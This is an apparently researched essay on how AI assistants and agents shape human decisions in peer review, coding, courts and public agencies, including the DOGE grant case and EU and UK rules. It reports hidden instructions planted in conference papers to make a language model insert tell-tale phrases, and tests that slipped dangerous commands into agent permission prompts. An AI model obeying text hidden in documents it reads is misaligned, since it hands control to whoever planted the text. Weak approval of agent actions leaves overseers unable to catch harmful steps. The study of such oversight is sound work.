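In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI, compared with 22.5% under the conservative policy, a difference of 69 percentage points. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 0.69 gives a range of about −0.10 to 0.10 score points. If the survey is right, using AI barely changed the average score.

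Kim and colleagues also ran some of the reviews through Pangram, software that estimates whether text is AI-generated. Among randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive policy. If that difference of 12.8 percentage points were the true increase in use, the same division would give a range of about −0.52 to 0.55 points. An effect of half a point could matter to a borderline paper.

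The true figure is uncertain. Pangram cannot detect a reviewer who used AI only to understand a paper, so it probably misses some of the increase. The survey relied on self-reports, included people other than the randomly assigned reviewers, and excluded those the organisers had caught breaking the ban. Neither calculation accounts for the uncertainty in these measures of use.

The organisers enforced the ban by hiding instructions in the papers that told a language model to include two unusual phrases in any review it produced. This identified 398 reviewers who had broken the ban while their own papers were under review, and the organisers rejected 497 of those papers. Reviewers who broke the ban therefore risked having their own papers rejected, which makes the level of reported use more striking.

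Even with near-identical averages, AI could have raised some papers' scores and lowered others', changing individual decisions. The spread of scores was also similar under the two policies, which makes large changes in both directions less likely, but some papers could still have swapped ranks.

Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Thakkar and colleagues at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2025, in which AI commented on reviews people had already written. Of the reviewers who received this feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and assessors who did not know which version was which judged them more informative. This is closer to the omission check in the asylum appeal, because the reviewer commits to a view before the AI suggests anything.

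### Judgements that people make before seeing the AI's answer

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This should protect him from the influence of the AI's first draft, but it may protect him less from what he has learned from the AI in earlier cases.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (18 December 2024), Glickman and Sharot tested this kind of carry-over. In their first experiment, people saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but an initial set of 50 participants was slightly biased, choosing "more sad" 53% of the time.

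The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were inconsistent, so the classifier could improve its predictions by giving the more common answer more often. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, it did not exaggerate that bias.

New participants first judged the faces without the classifier and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

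But the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's response also changed. They chose "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of these rounds and 61.4% in the last. They had learned the classifier's bias and were applying it to new faces. The bias did not grow when people worked with other humans' answers, and it grew less when the researchers told them the AI was a person. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgement, so carry-over can be useful as well as harmful.

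This changes how to interpret agreement between officials and an assistant. Suppose a caseworker writes her own assessment before opening the AI's version, and over several months the two become more alike. She may have learned to look for whatever the assistant usually emphasises, but an auditor might conclude that the assistant had become more accurate, or that the caseworker was independently reaching the same answers. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor would need some of the caseworker's assessments from before she used the assistant.

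The experiment differs greatly from casework, however. People made hundreds of half-second judgements about faces, and the AI was a narrow image classifier. Later experiments in the paper tested other kinds of judgement, including social ones, and a widely used image generator. A judge who spends a day on each appeal sees far fewer examples and has more time to think about each, so she may pick up an assistant's tendencies more slowly or not at all.

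Warnings worked better in classification tasks than in the autocomplete experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. In the first, the researchers told some participants how often the AI made mistakes, and in the second they gave a general warning. In both, the informed participants made fewer errors and were less likely to copy the AI's bias. In the third, a general warning reduced the bias in decisions people later made alone, but did not stop them from following the AI's mistakes while they were using it.

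One possible reason for the difference is that a classification task has right answers, so a person who knows that the AI makes errors can check the item herself. Someone writing about the death penalty has nothing comparable to check a suggestion against. If so, a warning should help an official more with a wrong date than with a slanted description of an appellant's behaviour.

### Slanted tools and ordinary ones

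The experiments that found the clearest shifts used material the researchers had deliberately slanted, while those with ordinary assistants mostly found little or no effect on what people decided. The experiments also differed in who took part and what the participants were deciding.

| Experiment | Who took part | What they were deciding | Did researchers slant the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | American adults from an online panel | Their own view of a health topic | Yes |
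| Wang and colleagues | American adults from an online panel | Whether to buy a product for an imaginary friend | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Adults from an online panel, nearly half with no negotiation experience | How to approach a fictional negotiation | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Survey participants | Their own view of a social issue | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Researchers reviewing for a conference | Whether real papers deserved acceptance | No |
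| Glickman and Sharot, first experiment | Research volunteers | Whether a group of faces looked sad or happy | They trained it on slightly biased human answers |

Of these six experiments, only the peer review trial involved professionals and real stakes. The reviewers' assistants had no deliberate slant to resist, and the rules forbade reviewers from asking them for a judgement, so the results don't show that professionals resist AI and lay people do not.

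Researchers have a good reason to test a deliberately slanted assistant. If an ordinary assistant did not change people's opinions, they could not tell whether people had resisted its influence or the assistant was balanced to begin with. Testing a slanted assistant shows whether people's opinions can be changed at all, but not how much an ordinary assistant changes them, because that also depends on how slanted the ordinary assistant is.

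In the search experiment, a summary that mentioned only harms lowered attitudes by 0.40 points. If influence were proportional to slant, a summary a quarter as slanted would lower them by 0.10. Xu and colleagues tested only one-sided summaries, so we don't know whether influence is proportional. A mild slant might have almost no effect, or it might have a disproportionately large one because nobody notices it.

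An ordinary assistant's slant may also vary between files. Its summary might lead with an appellant's inconsistencies in one case and with his injuries in another. Comparing averages would miss the effect on individual cases, as it would with the drafts of support payments that were right on average. An experiment could detect this effect by giving several judges different ordinary summaries of the same file.

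Officials may be harder to influence than online survey participants, because they know the subject, hear from both sides and have to give reasons. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits had less effect on people who already knew the topic, but familiarity did not reduce the effect of summaries of harms on attitudes. Officials also have backlogs and may use the same assistant every day for years, and none of these experiments reproduced those conditions.

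## Studies of AI assistants and agents in everyday work

Participants in experiments usually have to use the tool they are given, but people at work can often decide whether to use an assistant and for which tasks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, call this choice adoption, meaning that a person voluntarily and consistently consults an AI tool. They distinguish it from reliance, the rate at which people replace their first judgement with the tool's output. An override rate gives information only about reliance.

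### Where professionals let an assistant in

Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States from journalism, law, medicine, and public health and welfare. The interviewees used AI at several of the stages in the asylum appeal example.

Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff often used AI for e-discovery, which means gathering, organising and analysing digital records. This is mostly summarising, though searching also involves framing the question, because it settles what counts as relevant. One public-sector interviewee occasionally used AI for brainstorming, which is framing if the problem is still unclear and generating options if the problem is already clear. People in every field except law used AI to tailor communications, which is drafting. None of these uses includes execution.

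Lawyers therefore welcomed AI at one stage of their work but not at another. The interviewee who brainstormed with AI made a similar distinction, and believed in "authoring everything I write myself". On Simon's account of decision premises, writing everything oneself may protect the less important stage, because someone who writes every word of a report can still take its main idea from the assistant.

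A lawyer complained that a defence attorney can cross-examine a probation officer about a defendant's risk but cannot cross-examine a risk score. Several interviewees preferred chatbots to tools that give a single recommendation, because they could ask a chatbot follow-up questions. One pointed out that doctors are used to getting second opinions from colleagues this way. But conversation also makes an override harder to identify, because one exchange may contain a dozen suggestions, some of which the doctor prompted.

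The study is small. Only two of the 16 interviewees were from law, and five were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. It is better evidence that people draw these lines than of how many people agree on where to draw them.

### Which tasks people hand over

Product managers connect business goals, users' needs and the work of software engineers, a job that already involves delegating. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 of them at Microsoft and interviewed 15 for *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*. Among those who did not manage other people, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily.

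Ulloa and colleagues define delegation as the decision to transfer rights and responsibilities for a task, which a worker makes before using the tool. They found that three considerations shaped it:

- **Identity** is how closely the task fits the manager's sense of her role and expertise.
- **Accountability** is how far she feels responsible for the result, or expects colleagues to hold her responsible.
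- **Personal and social dynamics** include her own feelings about delegating, and whether her team is open about AI or attaches a stigma to it.

These considerations concern the worker's position more than the task's difficulty. A manager might delegate a hard data analysis but write an easy message to an unhappy customer herself, because she will have to answer for the message. The paper's subtitle quotes one firm limit: "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Under that limit, as under the rules for judges, an assistant could still do nearly all the work behind a decision that a person must answer for.

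Microsoft sells these tools and encourages its staff to use them, so managers elsewhere may delegate less, or feel freer to admit that they don't. Only 17% of the managers who received the survey answered it.

Choosing which tasks to delegate distorts the override rate as a measure of discretion. Suppose a caseworker has 100 letters to write. She writes 40 herself because she expects to disagree with the assistant's drafts of them. She asks for drafts of the other 60 and rejects six, an override rate of 10%. If she had asked for drafts of all 100, she might have rejected 30 of the first 40 as well, making her override rate 36%. She exercised at least as much discretion in the first case, but most of it before any draft existed. A bail judge has less opportunity to do this, because the court sends her a score for the hard cases as well as the easy ones.

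### Work that people could leave undone

People sometimes have discretion over whether to do a task at all. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied teaching assistants on a university machine learning course, who had to grade students' answers but could choose whether to add written feedback, and rarely did.

The researchers built a browser extension that showed teaching assistants an AI draft of the feedback for randomly selected answers, after they had graded each one. The 11 teaching assistants could send the draft, edit it, ignore it or write their own comment. The study covered 88 students over a semester.

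| Outcome | Effect of showing a draft | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that received feedback | 10.8 percentage points higher | 1.1 |
| Length of feedback | 39.8 characters longer | 3.45 |
| Total time in the feedback stage | 10.55 seconds longer | 4.19 |
| Students' rating of usefulness | 0.01 points lower | 0.06 |

For every 100 answers, the drafts led to feedback on about 11 that would otherwise have had none. The teaching assistants did not write feedback detectably faster with the drafts, and they spent more time in total because they wrote more of it. In interviews, they described the drafts as starting points that helped them put into words what they already wanted to say, or check that they had understood a student's answer. Expert evaluators generally preferred the AI-assisted feedback because it was more specific. Students rated feedback written with and without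 the drafts about the same, although the researchers had ratings for only some of it.

The effect of the drafts persisted from one assignment to the next, but the teaching assistants gave less feedback overall and used the drafts less as the semester went on. The drafts evidently made it easier to start writing feedback, but didn't give tired teaching assistants a lasting reason to continue.

In this study, AI seems to have helped people use their discretion well. But an override rate would not measure this benefit, because the comparison is with answers that had no draft to override. An ignored draft would also be hard to interpret, since the teaching assistant may have disagreed with it, or may have agreed but decided that the student did not need to hear it.

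Officials have optional work too. A benefits caseworker may be free to ask a claimant for a missing document before refusing the claim. If the assistant drafts that request, she may be more likely to send it. If it drafts only the refusal, refusing becomes easier than asking, though nobody has recommended it. Mahinpei and colleagues did not test whether drafting only one option favors that option, but it would follow if the teaching assistants wrote more because the drafts made it easier to begin. Whoever decides which tasks come with a draft would then have some influence over which optional tasks get done.

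### Approving and interrupting an agent

The largest body of data on execution concerns programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic sells Claude Code, used its own language model, Claude, to classify much of the data, and benefits commercially if customers trust agents with more work.

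Anthropic's study measures supervision in sessions and turns. A session is a series of turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working on an instruction and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but the user could switch on full auto-approve.

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
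|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5%, among people with around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newer users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

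This is plausible, but the figures compare people at different levels of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions probably like the product more than those who quit after ten. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users who always wanted it but took a while to change their settings.

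Users may also interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with overriding its decisions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, 7% from users who had enough help to continue alone, and 5% from users who were changing what they wanted.

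Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. The user makes a real decision at these points, but the agent determines when they occur and what the options are. This gives it some of the agenda setter's power, even if it has no goal of its own. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

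### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Anthropic published a second set of figures in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

The 97% could mean that users checked each action and nearly always agreed, or that they clicked "approve" without reading. A simple calculation shows why the rate alone cannot tell us which. Suppose a user would reject a share d of the agent's proposed actions if she examined them all properly, and that she notices a share c of those bad actions. If she never rejects an action she would have accepted on a proper look, then

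rejection rate = d × c

A careful user who notices everything (c = 1) and objects to 3% of actions rejects 3% of them. A careless user who would object to 22% of actions but notices only 13.6% of those also rejects about 3%. Both approve about 97 of every 100 prompts, but the careless user's approvals include about 19 actions she would have rejected if she had looked.

Separating these cases requires knowing which actions are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

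The results suggest that people often approve out of deference or inattention. But the testers were not working on their own projects, where a deleted file would have mattered to them, so regular users may be more careful. Fatigue also may not explain the whole decline, because people who get through 50 prompts may include those who were clicking fastest from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

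The difference between the 3% rejection rate and the 39% rate for plans is harder to interpret. People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and they are written in ordinary language. They may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult, or reject a plan just to request a revision. The same formula applies to plans, so a higher rejection rate could reflect closer attention, worse proposals or both. Anthropic planted commands to measure how often testers missed a bad action, but no one ran a similar test with plans.

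### What each approval asks of a person

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that approving an agent's actions requires more than reading every prompt. The person must understand the agent's goals, its plan, what it has done so far and the current state of the work, and must also judge each action as an expert in the task would and foresee what might go wrong.

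Suppose a benefits caseworker has an agent that can update records and send letters. At step 3, it replaces a claimant's address with one from an old form. At step 9, it asks, "Send the decision letter to the address on file?" The letter is correct, and the question accurately describes what the agent will do. The caseworker can spot the wrong address only if she remembers step 3 and knows which form the address came from.

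This burden grows faster than the number of prompts. In the worst case she would have to consider how each action interacts with every earlier one. For n actions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a task with five actions has 10 pairs and a task with 20 has 190. Most pairs will be harmless, but she needs some understanding of the whole task to know which ones to ignore. A bail judge reviewing a score has much less to check, because the score does not depend on what a tool did to the file earlier.

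Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the user has two jobs, finishing her own work and supervising the agent, and that every prompt interrupts the first. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, so it offers an explanation for the testers' behaviour but no separate measurement of it.

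Approving a plan in advance would avoid most of these interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. This saves time, but an agent can depart from its plan, or follow the plan and get a detail wrong.

Zhu and Cai's (2026) review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, notes that a person who approves a plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action, while a person who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The caseworker's agent might propose to check the claim, update the record and send the letter. She would be right to approve that plan, but she would still miss the wrong address. If the claim lacked a medical certificate and the plan should have included asking for it, she could approve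 every action the agent took and find nothing wrong, because the agent's mistake was never proposing the request.

An agency that wanted to catch both errors would need to make time for both kinds of review. Zhu and Cai note that a prompt can arrive after the meaningful decision, and that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying the person, not giving her control. If the caseworker's agent has already texted the claimant that the claim failed, asking the caseworker to approve the formal letter leaves her very little to decide.

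### Many small approvals or a few larger choices

One reading of this evidence is that agents give users many more chances to override the AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction set off around 10 actions on average. A user who gave four instructions and approved every action would therefore make roughly 40 choices.

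On paper, each of those choices meets the conditions for an override better than anything in the tribunal judge's work. Yet the results with planted commands suggest that people make poor use of their freedom to refuse. Many users also give up that freedom. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic then announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of its plans would use the automated check by default. When that check allows an action, the user is no longer asked to decide.

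The other reading is that people now exercise discretion when they set the goal and stop the work. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session, divide them into planning and execution, and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

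Users also needed knowledge to set goals well. When Anthropic's model rated a user as a novice at the task, about 15% of sessions ended in success that could be verified from the transcript, such as code passing its tests, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so users who asked for more checks could have looked more expert and also left more evidence of success. Still, the gap persisted when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work of similar value.

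The evidence on coding fits the second reading better. People object to plans much more than to single actions, they make most of the planning decisions, and experienced users interrupt more and approve less. Prompts to approve single actions look more like a temporary arrangement that users avoid when they can.

But stopping an agent at the right moment requires some of the attention that people save by not approving each step. Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Anthropic argues instead that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving everything. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is some evidence that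 experienced users are still watching, but it can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't include the times they should have stopped the agent and didn't.

Applying the division between planning and execution to an official's work is also risky. Choosing which events belong in an asylum timeline would count as execution under Anthropic's definition, since it concerns how to carry out an instruction. The tribunal judge could make every planning decision, by asking for a timeline and saying what it is for, and still get one that leaves out the doctor's letter. In programming, tests catch some of an agent's bad choices, but a timeline has no such test.

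Mistakes are also easier to undo in programming. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled across its customers were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. Courts and benefits offices usually carry out a decision by sending something to a member of the public. A programmer who stops an agent late can often restore the earlier version of a file, but if a caseworker stops one after it has sent a refusal, the claimant may have ended their lease before a correction arrives.

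## Cases and rules from courts and public agencies

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office President Trump created to cut spending, ran the process, and one of them used ChatGPT. Scholars and their associations sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled for them in May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to determine who had decided what.

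### How DOGE staff chose the grants

The president had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. NEH staff responded by rating grants made since January 2021 as low, medium or high for their connection to DEI and related subjects, or as "N/A" if they saw none. The DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to cancel. Fox searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality". He also gave ChatGPT the description of each N/A grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

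Fox asked ChatGPT whether each project related to DEI "at all", a question so broad that almost anything could qualify. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Fox and Cavanaugh never opened the applications and worked from short descriptions in a spreadsheet, so the projects had already been summarised before ChatGPT was used.

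ChatGPT also drafted the justifications, which Fox copied word for word into the spreadsheets that listed grants for cancellation. Fox sent the final list to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of it. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters themselves, typed McDonald's signature and sent the letters from an email address outside NEH.

This process was closer to a risk score than to the tribunal judge's timeline, because each answer was a yes or no that somebody could reject. But McDonald, the official with the legal authority to reject it, had lost the power to do so. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that grants should continue where the stated reason showed no link to DEI, then conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They were free to overrule ChatGPT, but the government could not give McMahon an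 example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason and sparing the grant.

Fox probably did not defer to ChatGPT, even if the override rate calculated from these spreadsheets is close to zero. He was already looking for grants to cancel when he wrote the question, and he defended several of the answers under oath. McDonald described the aim as a "clean slate". DOGE's lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 survived.

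McMahon linked 1,057 of the terminations to DEI labels, and about 420 had another basis. She found that staff also targeted grants simply because the Biden administration had awarded them. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes ChatGPT's output as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations, but a "no" from ChatGPT would not reliably have saved a grant. Like the caseworker who asks for a letter refusing a claim, Fox had largely decided the answer before ChatGPT produced anything.

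### Who answers for what ChatGPT wrote

The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and its staff had adopted the answers, so the labels were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing particular viewpoints, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by singling out grants about particular races, religions and sexes. She did not hold that using ChatGPT was unlawful in itself.

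McMahon also found that DOGE had taken over the authority that Congress gave NEH's chairperson over its grants. She called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". A court may therefore examine who actually made a decision when the official whose name is on it had no power to refuse. That would not help an appellant whose judge has full authority and willingly signs a draft she has barely checked.

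The result also depended on which records the court had. The government first gave it 27 documents, which contained nothing about the use of ChatGPT. McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700. Before she had them, she had ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on the question of DOGE's authority, but with the fuller record she decided that question in their favour.

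The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that Judge McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. One plaintiff's grant was meant to fund a year of work ending in April 2026, the month before the ruling.

The case came to light partly because it was so large. Nearly identical letters ended more than 1,400 grants, and some of the people who lost them belonged to national associations that could organise a lawsuit. Someone who loses a single benefits claim because of a poor AI summary may never learn that the summary existed. Cases like the grant terminations show what can happen when officials use an assistant, but not how often it happens.

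### Summaries for judges and ministers

In the UK immigration tribunal, the judge who signs the decision also has the authority to make it and hears the evidence herself, but she is under pressure to work quickly. Eastern Eye reports a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the number a year earlier. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, told judges that an AI assistant could work through a "decision-making tree" and summarise findings on points such as anonymity, the witness evidence and each side's arguments. He said judges would arrive at hearings better prepared because the assistant had already done this work.

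The judges' instructions let the assistant prepare a case but not analyse it. The two are hard to separate, even within a single witness statement. If a witness gave two dates for his arrest and explained why they differed, a summary that kept both dates but left out the explanation would make him look unreliable, even though it contained no analysis.

HM Courts and Tribunals Service says the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, which is much narrower than the uses in the training materials. Barristers have warned that such tools are unreliable, but Eastern Eye does not report any appeal that went wrong because of one.

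Another judicial use leaves much more of the work with the judge. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports a speech in which Sir Colin Birss, then Chancellor of the High Court, described how judges use AI to anonymise judgments, especially in family cases. The judge writes the judgment as usual, and the AI then suggests changes that she can use or ignore. She sees every suggestion, and they come after she has finished her reasoning. The AI might still miss a detail that identifies a child, such as the name of a small village school. But the judge wrote the text, so she is better placed to notice than a judge who has only read a timeline.

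The UK government used AI to summarize responses to a consultation during a review of the water industry. It said that its in-house tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

The themes Consult produces summarise the responses, but they also frame the debate for ministers, who will think about the public's views in those categories. Nobody recommends a policy at this stage, so a minister has no recommendation to override. Stokel-Walker argues that once officials use such a tool for important decisions, the way it filters responses becomes part of the decision.

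If the experts worked for 22 hours in total and spent a minute on each response, they could read 1,320 responses, or about 2.6% of the total. A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate how often Consult puts a response under the wrong theme. If the experts found mistakes in 10% of the sample, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 12%.

The same sample would be poor at finding a rare but important point. Suppose 20 engineers wrote in about the same dangerous fault in a type of pipe, and Consult left it out of the themes. The chance that none of those 20 responses appeared in the sample is roughly

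(1 − 0.026)²⁰ ≈ 0.59

The experts would therefore have a 59% chance of never seeing the problem. They could improve their odds by searching for specific subjects, but only if they already suspected that something was missing.

Reading all 50,000 responses at a minute each would take more than 800 hours, and a team of tired officials would also miss things and sort similar responses inconsistently. Consult may well be better than the realistic alternative of having officials read everything. The 22 hours of checks give some assurance about the themes Consult found, but much less about what it left out.

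### Rules for what happens before the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid this restriction by having a human take the last step.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that only the lender made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would count as deciding, and it could not explain the score as SCHUFA could.

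The ruling protects people while a decision is being prepared, because the court considered how the lender uses the score in practice as well as the lender's freedom to ignore it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. But as the Dane County trial showed, decisions that agree with a score are imperfect evidence that the decision-maker relied on it.

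It is unclear how far the judgment's reasoning extends to an assistant. The tribunal judge's timeline does not estimate a probability about the appellant, and she might not draw strongly on it if she also reads the bundle and hears his evidence. UK courts would not have to follow the judgment, because it came after Brexit.

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts AI systems for certain sensitive uses, including systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, in a "high-risk" category with extra duties. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Systems that only perform a preparatory task, or that improve work a person has already completed, can qualify for this exemption unless they profile people.

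If the asylum appeal took place in the EU, the supplier could argue that the exemption applies because a timeline is only preparation. The appellant could reply that omitting the doctor's letter from the timeline materially influenced the outcome. His argument seems stronger, because the exemption depends on the absence of significant risk. But the supplier makes the first assessment, before the tool has been used in a real appeal.

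The EU AI Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, which suits a narrow tool better than a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. Under Article 25, an agency that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose can take on a supplier's duties. But someone has to notice that the use has changed, and an official who starts pasting evidence into a chatbot may not think of it as introducing a new system.

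None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amending law had moved their start dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

According to Mint, the Gujarat High Court in India has a policy that forbids judges and court staff to use AI to decide cases, draft orders, evaluate evidence or assist with judicial reasoning. They may use it for administrative tasks such as transcription and case management. The Punjab and Haryana High Court also barred judges from using AI for legal research and for drafting judgments in the same month, and the Kerala High Court took a similar position in 2025.

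A ban on AI drafting directly addresses the advantage of writing the only draft, because the judge never receives an AI version that takes effort to replace. The court loses whatever time the drafts would have saved. It must also decide which tasks count as administration. Indexing the evidence might look like case management, but the judge may never open a doctor's letter that the AI has filed under "general correspondence".

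A ban is also hard to enforce. At the machine learning conference, reviewers admitted using language models that the rules had forbidden. A judge who breaks a ban has a reason to hide it, so a court that bans AI could know less about its use than a court that permits and records it.

### Rules for the final choice and the record

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for her own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Of these rules, Article 14 most clearly protects the power to override a system. But that power is of little use to a judge who has no reason to doubt a timeline the system has produced.

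The UK judiciary's position statement makes judges responsible for every AI output they use, which protects their discretion over the final decision. Legal Cheek reports that the statement also creates a steering group under the lead judge for AI, which will be the only route for developing, piloting and introducing tools. The group could also protect judges' discretion during preparation by rejecting a badly designed template before any judge relied on it.

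Birss, the lead judge, has described a stricter standard for his own work. When he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version. Lee's *Seven key insights* quotes him calling AI "a poor and unsafe tool" for finding an answer the user does not know and cannot recognise as correct.

By Birss's standard, a judge could safely ask for a paragraph on a familiar area of law, but not for a timeline of evidence she has yet to read. The tribunal's training materials encourage judges to get timelines while preparing for hearings, when they are least likely to know the evidence. The rule that judges must read the underlying documents would bring this use closer to that standard, if they read them before relying on the timeline.

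Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police agencies to have a policy that any report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose that fact and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and of any video or audio used to create the report.

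Keeping the first draft lets a defence lawyer who obtains it see whether the officer added or removed something important. If the AI draft said that a suspect "stepped back" and the signed report says that he "lunged", the lawyer can ask the officer why. But the lawyer can't tell from the comparison whether the draft influenced the officer's memory, because if the AI wrote "lunged" and the officer accepted it without remembering it, the two versions would match.

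The law also does not require the agency to keep every intermediate draft. Suppose an officer asks the AI for five versions and signs the fifth without changing a word. The first draft and the final report might differ greatly, so he would appear to have rewritten the AI's work when he had only asked it to try again. Saving the prompts and all five drafts would show what happened, but it would also give the agency more material to store and disclose.

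| Rule | The final choice | The preparation | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Does not require a better human review | Treats a score as the decision if the lender relies strongly on it | Helps people find out how the score worked |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No direct protection | Exempts some preparatory tools, but not those with a significant risk of harm | The supplier must document why its tool is exempt |
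| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer can disregard, reverse or stop the system | Covers the system's design, but does not make anyone read the original evidence | Covered separately, by a duty to log events |
| UK judicial statement | The judge must approve every output | The judge must verify outputs, and a steering group controls new tools | The 2025 guidance imposes no duty to keep drafts |
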